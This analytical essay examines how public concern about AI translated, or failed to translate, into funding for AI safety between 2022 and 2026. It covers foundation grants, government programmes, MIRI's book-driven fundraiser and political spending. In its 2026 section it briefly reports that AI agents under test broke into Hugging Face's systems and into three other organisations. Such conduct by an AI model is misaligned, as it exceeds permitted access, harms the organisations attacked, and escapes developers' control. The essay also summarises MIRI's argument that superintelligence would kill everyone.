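OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. AI existential-risk organisations had just lost one of their largest funders when their subject became front-page news. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Public concern about AI rose sharply that year and has stayed high, but private funding for AI safety hardly changed.

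### How worried people became

Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
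| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's question was longer in 2021, but the whole rise in concern came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. The December survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, when many Americans had probably not tried it. ChatGPT's spread, the release of GPT-4 and both letters all came between the two surveys, so the figures can't show which of them worried people.

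The overall figure has been stable since 2023, but it has changed a lot within some age groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. This shift is probably bad for charities, since people in their twenties usually have less money to give.

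Pew's question is also not about extinction. In the 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone afraid of losing their job to AI has no obvious reason to fund research on controlling systems more capable than humans.

### What the letters brought in

Contributions to FLI rose from $0.02 million in 2022 to $4.9 million in 2023. It is unclear whether the pause letter caused the increase, because the donors aren't public and some of the money may have come from Buterin's gift through a related organisation. Even if all of it came from new supporters, it was less than 1% of the recorded value of Buterin's gift, which also let FLI campaign without asking the public for money.

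Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made its $4 million grant to the Center for AI Safety in April 2023, a month before the Center's statement on AI risk, so the statement's publicity can't have prompted the grant. The grant probably contributed to the publicity. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) gives the statement as its first example of how Open Philanthropy's early funding contributed to awareness of AI risk. A funder has an interest in claiming such successes, but the Center had lost its FTX money and would have found it harder to run a global campaign without this grant.

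MIRI's fundraisers can't show whether the letters attracted new small donors, because MIRI held no public fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

### Three years of flat private funding

*Historical EA funding data* adjusts its Open Philanthropy totals for 2024 and 2025 to include unpublished grants, and warns that these totals are "really not comparable with earlier years".

The most consistent figures are for technical research. Ajeya Cotra, who led this part of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that it had recommended about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount by mid-October 2023. Berger puts the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million.

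| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical research | $25M | $25M by October | $50M |
| SFF, AI grants | under $6M (average for 2019–2022) | $30M | $13M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, all grants | $12M | $6.7M | $5.4M |
| FTX Future Fund, AI grants | $24M–$32M | none | none |

At the same pace, Open Philanthropy's technical grants would have reached about $32 million by the end of 2023. About two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 grants went to AI safety, as did about $4 million of its 2024 grants. If the share was also two thirds in 2022, these funders together gave between $63 million and $71 million in 2022, about $66 million in 2023 and about $67 million in 2024.

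These sums are rough because SFF's figure for 2022 is an average and the table leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants for policy work and training. By the broader outside tally, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023 and $64 million in 2024. But there is no sign of a surge in 2023, when SFF's increase roughly replaced the money from FTX. In 2024, the growth in Open Philanthropy's technical grants roughly replaced SFF's increase.

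### Why the largest funder didn't spend more

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. By March 2024 they had regained about half of the loss, which left them at about three-quarters of their level at the end of 2021.

Yet its giving across all causes kept growing. Open Philanthropy (2023) reports over $650 million in grants for 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, and Berger puts the 2023 total at more than $750 million. The cuts affected global health most. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to GiveWell's recommended charities, but gave $350 million.

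Berger explains why AI funding was better protected. Open Philanthropy requires each grant to do a minimum amount of good per dollar, and raises that minimum when money is short. Many global health grants are close to the minimum, so even a small rise excludes a lot of them. Grants for global catastrophic risks vary much more, with some far above the minimum and others far below, so a small rise changes few decisions.

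FTX's collapse strengthened the case for spending more on AI. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars in the long run. After the collapse, its estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half. When Open Philanthropy lacks better data, it assumes that each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to total funding. If expected funding fell from $40 billion to $20 billion, for example, the next dollar would do twice as much good.

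Even so, FTX's collapse made Open Philanthropy more cautious. It raised its standard for catastrophic-risk grants, partly to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX years. An earlier grant to help buy Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford, as an events venue no longer met the standard, and Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell. It also paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. It then aimed to roughly double its spending in this area over the next few years, if it could find enough grants that met the higher standard.

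Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them only doubled. The three people who had led or worked on its technical AI safety grants all left those roles in 2021. Ajeya Cotra began making grants in autumn 2022 and spent the first few months helping researchers who had lost funding from FTX. Until October 2023 she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on technical AI safety. She decided against a public call for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. She believed that the giving could quickly double with more staff.

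Understaffing can't be the whole explanation. Cotra herself pointed out that technical grants in 2022 and 2023 were considerably larger than in the several years before, when more people had worked on them. Peter Favaloro, who took over the programme in late 2024, also thought Open Philanthropy had too few grantmakers. But when its staff looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

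Berger says the main reasons Open Philanthropy didn't expand sooner included its staff's disappointment with earlier technical grants and the difficulty of hiring senior people. He thinks it was slow to see that better AI models were making the research more useful, and that its spending was still too slow in 2024. The timing of multi-year grants may have distorted some of the yearly figures, but it can't explain why the grantmakers themselves thought they were giving too little.

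Public attention influenced Open Philanthropy's thinking. New laws, international meetings and government AI safety institutes made policy work look more likely to succeed. AI risk was also no longer neglected in the news, though Berger still saw little money from other philanthropists. The attention also brought opposition. Journalists asked whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence on the debate, and by 2024 a well-organised lobby was fighting AI safety regulation. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing their systems.

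### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The Long-Term Future Fund is a better guide to giving by individual donors because anyone could give to it and most of its grants went to AI safety. By August 2023 it was short of money. Caleb Parikh, who ran its parent organisation, EA Funds, wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that the fund could spend $1 million a month on projects that met its standard. He expected only about $120,000 a month from donors and $240,000 in matching money, which would leave a monthly shortfall of $640,000.

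Donations had been falling for a year, during much of which ChatGPT was in the news and Pew's measure of concern was in the middle of a 14-percentage-point rise. Parikh thought the fall was partly due to low technology share and cryptocurrency prices. In its appeal to donors, the fund also blamed the FTX collapse, which had left many other organisations looking for money at the same time.

The fund was receiving many good applications, including a large number from people in the MATS mentorship programme who wanted to continue their research. Lawrence Chan, one of the fund's managers, wanted to fund between a third and half of the AI safety proposals he had read, far more than the fund could afford. Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million in grants would be among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of more than about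 $2 million.

Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022, then replaced its fixed grant with a match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both sides wanted the fund to become more independent, so that people running small projects would rely less on a single funder and feel freer to criticise it.

The fund sought $6.2 million for those six months, including $200,000 for running costs. It needed $2.7 million from donors, and Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 they gave, up to $3.5 million. By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million with the match. By 21 December they had used up the match, which required at least $1.75 million in donations. The fund had therefore raised at least $5.25 million in about four months, or about 85% of its target.

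That works out to at least $440,000 a month from donors, more than three times what Parikh had expected. A clear request with a generous match had raised monthly donations to a level that a year of headlines had not, although donors also tend to give more in December. Most of these donors already knew the fund, so the appeal doesn't show how the wider public would have responded.

The fund never reached its intended level of spending. It planned to give $8.4 million in 2024 but gave $5.4 million, less than half of the $12 million a year ($1 million a month) it had considered ideal.

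The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, although it still had about $3.7 million. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the fund's managers had found other work they considered more valuable. Many other funders were by then making similar grants, and the fund's unusual projects created legal difficulties for the charity that housed it.

About a quarter of the old fund's remaining money went to a successor with full-time staff. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the old fund made more than 820 grants over nine years, worth just under $35 million in total. The new fund started with about $1 million and is asking donors for much more.

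### Governments and companies

Most of the new money in 2023 came from outside philanthropy.

| Programme | Amount | Open to existential-risk charities? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce | £100M | Only a small part, through research grants | Became a permanent institute with a budget to 2030 |
| US National Science Foundation programme | $20M over two years | Yes, for research by US nonprofits | No known extension beyond 2024 |
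| AI companies' joint fund | $10M | Probably, for research on testing AI models | About $3M in grants in 2024 |
| OpenAI's grants | $10M | Yes, for technical research | About $9.9M in grants in 2024; no known second round |

The British government announced its £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, a month after the pause letter. Governments seldom design a programme of that size in a month, so the letter probably mattered less than the general interest in ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. Its parent department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the following four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, about a sixth less than the 2025–26 budget.

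This is still far more durable than anything else that began in 2023. It may help that the institute no longer depends on public alarm. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's £240 million for those four years is part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research. Ministers who mainly want economic growth from AI have a reason to keep funding the institute.

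Charities can get only a little of this money. The AI Security Institute tests AI models, advises policymakers and employs its own researchers. It also reports more than £15 million in grant funding, less than a quarter of one year's budget. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum size. Such grants could help a research group but not an organisation that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

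The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, planned to spend $10 million a year on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, so at most $15 million was new money for the field. Research organisations such as Redwood Research could apply, but they had to compete with university departments working on more general problems, such as making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

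In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint fund, initially worth $10 million. It mainly supports better ways of testing AI models, including red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The fund gave only about $3 million in 2024, so most of the initial money was probably left for later years.

In December 2023, OpenAI announced grants for academics, students, nonprofits and independent researchers to work on technical problems, such as how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme in May 2024, but it has since helped fund outside research through the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

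The two company programmes were worth $20 million in total. Microsoft alone agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, 500 times as much. A company grant of a few hundred thousand dollars could pay for a year's work at a small research group, but the programmes did not change who paid for most of the field.

### Worry and giving

The 14-point rise in Pew's survey represents roughly 36 million American adults. If one in a thousand of them had given $50, charities would have received $1.8 million, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund's donors gave in the last four months of 2023. A small organisation would easily have noticed even this low rate of giving. But donations to the fund had been falling until it appealed to its existing supporters.

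Hardly anyone asked people worried about AI to donate, so it would be wrong to conclude that they refuse to give. The Long-Term Future Fund published its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where few people new to AI risk would see it. EA Funds had one full-time employee, and Parikh estimated that it devoted about 100 times as much time to evaluating grants as to raising money. FLI and MIRI were relying mostly on earlier cryptocurrency gifts. Someone who read about the pause letter in a newspaper and wanted to donate $50 would have had to look hard for a suitable charity.

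Newcomers might also have wondered whether to trust the charities. One long-time donor commented on Parikh's post that the fund had looked like a "slush fund" through which insiders paid their friends, but later added that this impression might be outdated or unfair. If someone already in the movement could see the fund this way, a stranger would have been hard to persuade to support unfamiliar researchers whose work few outsiders can judge.

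Expressing concern about AI in a survey is also easy, and people who are concerned may want different things. Some will want stricter laws or job protection, and others will use AI less. None of these responses requires a donation to an AI existential-risk organisation.

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, while Coefficient's AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to almost triple in 2026. The level of concern reached in 2023 may have encouraged some of this growth, for example by making policy work more promising, but a further rise in concern can't explain it.

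## MIRI's 2025 book and the fundraiser that followed

In September 2025 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if anyone uses today's methods to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans), everyone on Earth will die. MIRI held its first public fundraiser since 2019 that December, which makes the book an unusually good test of whether public attention brings in donations. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and three large donors together gave eight times as much.

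The book was part of a change in strategy. MIRI began cutting back its technical research in late 2020, and later concluded that this research was moving too slowly to prevent a disaster. MIRI (2024) told supporters that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence.

### A bestseller that lost money

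According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number 7 on the New York Times nonfiction list. Author interviews on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's podcast and many other programmes drew millions of views. The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon endorsed the book. Some journalists called it a must-read, while others dismissed it.

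Yudkowsky and Soares had warned before publication that they would probably never "see a dime" from the book. MIRI says that producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned, but doesn't give the amount. MIRI's total spending rose from a projected $5.6 million in 2024 to about $7.1 million in 2025. The extra $1.5 million is only a rough guide to the cost of the book, because MIRI was also hiring for its new teams and some existing staff worked on the launch.

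MIRI's reserves suggest that few people sent money without being asked. MIRI (2024) expected to start 2025 with $16 million. After spending $7.1 million, it expected to end the year with $10 million, not counting the fundraiser. Donations and investment gains together had therefore brought in only about $1.1 million. The figures are rounded, but they make a wave of spontaneous gifts in the autumn unlikely.

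### The December appeal

MIRI tries to keep two years of spending in reserve. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it wanted $16 million and was $6 million short. MIRI said how much the fundraiser brought in would help determine whether it added one or two people or many more to its communications team of about seven.

The $6 million goal included $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which would match the first $1.6 million from other donors dollar for dollar. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that matching pledges were new that year. SFF wanted organisations to depend less on its money, so it gave a boost in its evaluation to applicants that accepted a matching pledge.

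SFF lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, the third-largest published recommendation of the round. It marks $1,392,000 of this as a matching pledge and the other $215,000 as a "speculation grant", which SFF awards before a round is complete. MIRI described the whole $1.6 million as conditional on other donations, but the $215,000 may not have been. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were on an SFF panel that year, though a separate panel was responsible for 97% of the recommendation.

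The fundraiser started slowly. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December alone. Both the match and the US tax year ended that night, so it's impossible to tell which deadline mattered more. MIRI's first count came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to secure the full match, which suggests that some donors were watching the total. Late cheques, employers' matching gifts and payments from donor-advised funds then raised the count to $1,802,437.

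MIRI gives two totals for the fundraiser, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437. The first includes SFF's contribution rounded to $1.6 million, and the second includes the exact amount.

| | Donors | Share of donations | Amount | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning donors | 155 | 62% | $1.12M | $7,200 |
| New donors | 195 | 38% | $0.68M | $3,500 |
| All donors | about 350 | 100% | $1.80M | $5,150 |

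Most people gave less than the averages, since only about 50 individuals gave roughly $5,000 or more. MIRI also counts all its anonymous donors as one person, so the real number of donors was somewhat higher.

MIRI has not said how the new donors found it. Some may have read the book, while others may have known of MIRI for years without donating. They gave an average of $3,500, which is a lot for someone who has just heard of an organisation, and a few large gifts probably account for much of the money.

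If only one million different people watched an interview with the authors, and every new donor was one of them, then about one viewer in 5,000 gave. The true rate was probably lower, since the book also reached people through reviews, shops and friends.

### The gifts of early 2026

In January an anonymous donor offered MIRI the last $2.9 million of its $6 million goal. Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. When MIRI announced both gifts in June 2026, it had raised about $16.3 million since the fundraiser began.

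| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New donors | $0.68M | 4% |
| Returning donors | $1.12M | 7% |
| SFF | $1.60M | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.90M | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.00M | 61% |
| Total | $16.30M | 100% |

Adding this to the $10 million that MIRI expected to have left gives $26.3 million, enough for about 3.3 years of spending at $8 million a year. Without Moskovitz's gift, MIRI would have had enough for about two years.

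The anonymous gift also makes it harder to say what the small donations achieved. If that donor was willing to fill a gap of any size, every extra dollar from the public in December reduced the January gift. A $1,000 donation would have saved the anonymous donor $2,000 while SFF was still matching, and $1,000 after that. The small donors couldn't have known this. The anonymous donor may have had a limit, and may have been more willing to help because hundreds of other people had given. But MIRI might have ended up with about the same amount if the public had given less.

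### Was it really MIRI's best fundraiser?

MIRI calls the drive the strongest in its history. It raised 36% more than the 2017 drive, which took place at the height of a cryptocurrency boom. But SFF's matching money accounts for the whole increase, and US consumer prices rose by a little over 30% between the two drives.

| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 358 | about 350 |
| Total with matching money | $2.50M | $3.40M |
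| Matching money from major donors | $0.30M | $1.60M |
| Total without matching money | $2.20M | $1.80M |
| The same, in 2025 prices | about $2.9M | $1.8M |

Apart from the match, donors gave 18% less than in 2017, or almost 40% less after inflation. The number of donors was about the same, even though MIRI had no book to promote in 2017 and now had a bestseller and millions of views. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) gives 341 donors for 2017 instead of 358, probably because MIRI was still processing donations, but the difference is too small to matter.

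However, two cryptocurrency investors, Vitalik Buterin and Christian Calderon, gave $1.13 million of the 2017 total. Excluding matching funds, everyone else gave about $1.07 million, or $1.4 million in 2025 prices. The 2025 figure was about 28% higher than that. This comparison slightly favours 2025, because that year's figure still includes its largest gifts, whose sizes MIRI hasn't published.

Compared with the 2019 drive, another reasonable baseline, the 2025 drive had about 35% more donors and raised roughly 2.4 times as much after inflation, even excluding SFF's match. The public response therefore looks weak or strong depending on the baseline year. It was small given the publicity, but good for an organisation that hadn't held a fundraiser in six years.

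### Why didn't more people give?

The six-year gap probably led some donors to stop giving to MIRI and made others more generous. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives a historical total of 4,872 contributors as of April 2026. Excluding the 195 new donors, only about 3% of previous contributors returned for the 2025 drive. Many of the others must have given long ago, and some may have lost touch with MIRI or lost interest. Those who returned gave an average of $7,200, compared with about $2,300 per donor in 2019.

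The 2025 total may include gifts that people would otherwise have made in 2024. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped the idea because it still had two years of reserves. When a reader asked why anyone should donate to MIRI, a staff member replied that it was reasonable to wait for a proper appeal the following year.

The effect of MIRI's change of strategy on donations is harder to assess. MIRI said beforehand that it didn't know how many supporters of its research would also pay for political work. It also thought the new approach might be easier to fund, because the case for it is simpler and less technical. The 155 returning donors show that some old supporters stayed, but MIRI has not published the number who were asked and refused.

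Comments on MIRI (2025)'s appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum suggest why a donor might hesitate. One commenter wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years, and asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. An employee replied that MIRI was asking for money from "only one of the two kinds of donors", those willing to pay for a range of unusual experiments, many of which will fail. The employee accepted that most of the forum's readers are the other kind, who want to measure what their money achieves.

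The same employee called the book a clear success, and said that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This frankness is admirable, but it gives a careful donor little basis for a decision. Other commenters objected to the book itself, quoting a review in the magazine *Asterisk* that complained that the book repeats its authors' conclusions from 2008 even though AI now works very differently. The employee answered that the danger comes from a system's power and goals, whichever technique produces the system. These few forum comments may not represent donors' views, but MIRI was asking for an unusual amount of trust.

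Cryptocurrency prices also fell for much of the last quarter of 2025, and MIRI thinks this may have reduced donations from people who had become rich from cryptocurrency. That could explain the lack of another gift like Buterin's, but not why so few new people gave, since a reader can donate $50 without having profited from cryptocurrency.

The most likely reason for the small number of new donors is that the book wasn't meant to raise money. MIRI says the book's main purpose was to "raise an alarm", and the authors published a draft treaty on its website when it came out. A reader who is convinced that only an international agreement can prevent extinction may well write to a politician instead of donating. MIRI didn't appeal for donations until more than two months after publication, and it told readers of the appeal that it already had $10 million. There is no survey of the book's readers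 that could confirm this explanation.

### Did the book persuade the large donors?

MIRI may have gained much more from the book through a few rich people than through its new small donors. The $2.9 million gift and Moskovitz's $10 million gift both came within months of publication. If the book cost about $1.5 million, the new donors' $685,000 covered less than half of that, but the book would have paid for itself if it was responsible for 15% of Moskovitz's gift.

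The timing is almost the only evidence for this. Moskovitz knew about AI risk before the book came out, since he and Cari Tuna had been funding work on it for a decade. He also already knew MIRI, which lists Open Philanthropy as its largest contributor, at $15.9 million in total. That figure can't include the new $10 million, because the grants from 2016 to 2020 already account for more than $10.8 million of it.

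The book could still have changed his opinion of MIRI, though MIRI's announcement does not give his reasons. When Open Philanthropy made its largest known grant to MIRI in 2020, MIRI was mainly a research institute. By 2026 it was mostly trying to influence politicians and the public, and a bestseller is good evidence that it can reach them.

MIRI might have received $10 million that year even without the book, because Moskovitz's money was already funding Coefficient's huge expansion of AI grants in 2026. Epoch AI and Redwood Research each received several times as much from him as MIRI did, and neither had a bestselling book. But Epoch and Redwood do research, so their grants are an imperfect guide to what a campaigning organisation could expect.

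The anonymous donor was at least partly responding to the fundraiser, since the gift was meant to complete its goal. MIRI hasn't said whether the donor had read the book. SFF had made its pledge before the fundraiser began, and Tallinn had supported MIRI for over a decade.

The book's influence on politicians, which its authors wanted more than donations, is better documented. MIRI says several members of Congress told it that the book had affected their thinking. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book convinced Representative Greg Casar of the extinction risk before the AI incidents of 2026. He also quotes Soares describing a meeting in Washington that began with one representative and grew to about six. Mowshowitz is not neutral, as he served on the three-member SFF panel that recommended most of MIRI's grant. The meeting also took place a year after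 publication, when events had made many politicians anxious about AI, so it is unclear how much the book contributed.

### Whether the new donors gave again

MIRI has not published how many of the 195 new donors gave again in 2026. Its latest posts as of early November include an announcement of its AI news channel and a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of the book, but no new fundraiser.

The large gifts may be part of the reason. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money because it had missed its goal, but the gifts from the anonymous donor and Moskovitz removed the need. Some people who first gave in December 2025 may never give again because nobody asks them.

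The loss would be small compared with MIRI's budget. If 40% of the new donors gave the same average amount again, MIRI would receive about $274,000, or 3% of the $8 million it expected to spend in 2026. To cover the whole budget with gifts of that size, it would need almost 2,300 donors, more than six times as many as in the 2025 drive.

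## Incidents, campaign groups and election money in 2026

AI risk got much more attention in the second half of 2026 than it had when MIRI's book came out. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, and a group of AI employees published an open letter. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Between the two pauses, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

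Far more of the recorded money went to elections than to protest groups, and donors gave much of it before July.

### Protest groups on tiny budgets

The groups with the most to gain from public alarm were very small at the start of 2026. A March protest in San Francisco against the race between AI companies drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In December 2025, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, was trying to raise €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. Other donors had promised to match gifts, so the public needed to give only about €10,500. PauseAI's donation page listed 15 donors at one point, but the list may be incomplete because the page asked people with larger gifts to use bank transfers.

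Its national branches were also short of money. *One year of PauseAI UK* said that the international organisation could fund the British branch only until the end of June 2026, after which the branch had no funding. One reader took this to mean that it had about a month to find £25,000. In an earlier appeal, *PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore asked for $150,000 to keep the American organisation going until mid-2025. Its costs were roughly $295,000 a year, including $260,000 for salaries. Redwood Research's 2026 grant from Coefficient was about $35 million a year, nearly 120 times that organisation's annual costs.

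It is too early to say how much the incidents changed this. PauseAI raises money through donations, merchandise and grants, and its first accounts run from February 2024 to December 2025. Annual accounts for PauseAI, the American group Encode and the British group ControlAI that cover autumn 2026 will not appear until 2027. Unless the groups publish figures themselves, outsiders can't calculate how much their income rose, or how much of it came from small gifts and how much from foundations.

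The best indirect evidence is a late-November appeal, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), which argues that grassroots groups are still badly underfunded compared with the rest of the field and need more money within weeks. Gates used to run such a group, and the post relies on descriptions written by the groups, so it is hardly a neutral source. Its claim is also compatible with a large percentage rise in funding, because a group whose income doubled from $100,000 to $200,000 would still be tiny.

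Newly worried donors also had an awkward choice between two PauseAI organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a September post on a blog with many readers in effective altruism, recommended getting involved with PauseAI but explained that the international and American organisations had recently fallen out and separated. The author sided with the international one, which was not yet established in the United States.

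At least one new campaign, Irreplaceable, had money. It launched on 28 August and began recruiting organisers for student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that it offered organisers $2,000 a week, close to the €2,100 PauseAI planned to pay a volunteer for a whole year. Irreplaceable doesn't disclose its donors. Protos is openly hostile and calls the campaign only "ostensibly grassroots", but a group that could afford such wages at launch probably had a wealthy backer.

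The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also campaigns with very little money from the public. It reports more than 1,800 donations since 2014, or about 150 a year. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser alone had more than twice as many donors.

### Four kinds of gift

US law treats a gift to a campaign group differently from a gift to a candidate. The main categories of recipient are charities, advocacy groups, candidates' campaigns and super PACs. Charities and advocacy groups are known as 501(c)(3)s and 501(c)(4)s, after sections of the tax code. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but can't give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with one.

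| Recipient | Tax deduction for the donor | Limit per donor | What it may do | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Yes | None | Some lobbying, no support for candidates | Usually not |
| Advocacy group | No | None | Unlimited lobbying, and some support for candidates | Usually not |
| Candidate's campaign | No | $3,500 per election | Anything that helps the candidate win | Yes, above $200 |
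| Super PAC | No | None | Advertising and other independent spending | Yes, but a donor may be an advocacy group |

A donor can give a candidate $7,000 in total, half for the primary (the vote in which a party chooses its candidate) and half for the general election. If the donor pays 40% tax and could deduct a charitable gift in full, they could give a charity about $11,700 at the same cost, because the deduction would save them $4,700 in tax. Donors can also avoid capital gains tax when they give a charity or an advocacy group shares that have risen in value, but not when they give shares to a campaign.

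Candidates can't take money from companies or foundations, so they can't accept any of Coefficient's billions, but 100 people giving $7,000 each can provide $700,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, politicians prefer this "hard money" to super PAC advertising because they control how it is spent. Even members of Congress who are certain to win want it, since they can pass it to colleagues or their party in return for favours. A moderately large group of well-paid people can therefore gain influence that one billionaire or thousands of people giving $25 couldn't easily match.

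An advocacy group can also hide the source of election money. If a donor gives to the group and the group gives to a super PAC, the public record shows only the group's name. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that pro-regulation groups had received millions of dollars from people whose identities were not public.

### AI employees as political donors

Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* examined campaign records up to the end of March 2026. It found 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. About 70 Anthropic employees gave an average of $12,500 each. Half of them gave $6,500 or less, while the three largest donors gave about $285,000, almost a third of the Anthropic total.

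Anthropic's employees gave about another third of their total to two candidates. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator, received more than $110,000. Both had written state laws requiring AI companies to be open about safety. These donations were almost certainly about AI, but employees' donations to other candidates may have been about other issues, such as abortion or taxes.

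The records have some errors. For example, they listed one person's $17,500 under OpenAI, although the donor had moved to Anthropic in 2024. That amount is nearly 6% of OpenAI's total. Transformer's enthusiasm about a "secret weapon" deserves some caution, because its main donor is Coefficient, some of whose employees also gave to the two candidates. But the figures come from public filings that anyone can check.

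The employees made these gifts more than three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't have been responding to the incidents. A better explanation is that they had high pay, valuable company shares and strong views about AI, and knew they faced a well-funded opponent.

### The two sides

That opponent was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025. It wants light national regulation and opposes separate state rules. Its main donors are OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. The network copied the strategy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had used a huge reserve of money to reward friendly politicians and frighten the others.

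Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's advocacy group, Public First Action. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the group can't use the company's two donations to influence elections. But the group can spend that money on public education and save more of its other donors' money for campaigns, which weakens the restriction.

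Bores's primary in Manhattan became the main contest between the two networks. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or attack Bores. Most of this spending also came before the incidents. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a count of $43.3 million spent on congressional races by 22 June, a day before Bores's primary.

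Several smaller pro-safety groups became active later in the campaign. Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October for its super PAC and advocacy group. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group opposed candidates of both parties who had AI industry support. Another new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

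| Group | Best-known donors | Size | Results in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Dario Amodei; Anthropic, for work other than elections | Over $63M spent, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers | $11.7M raised by mid-October | Both of its main targets lost |
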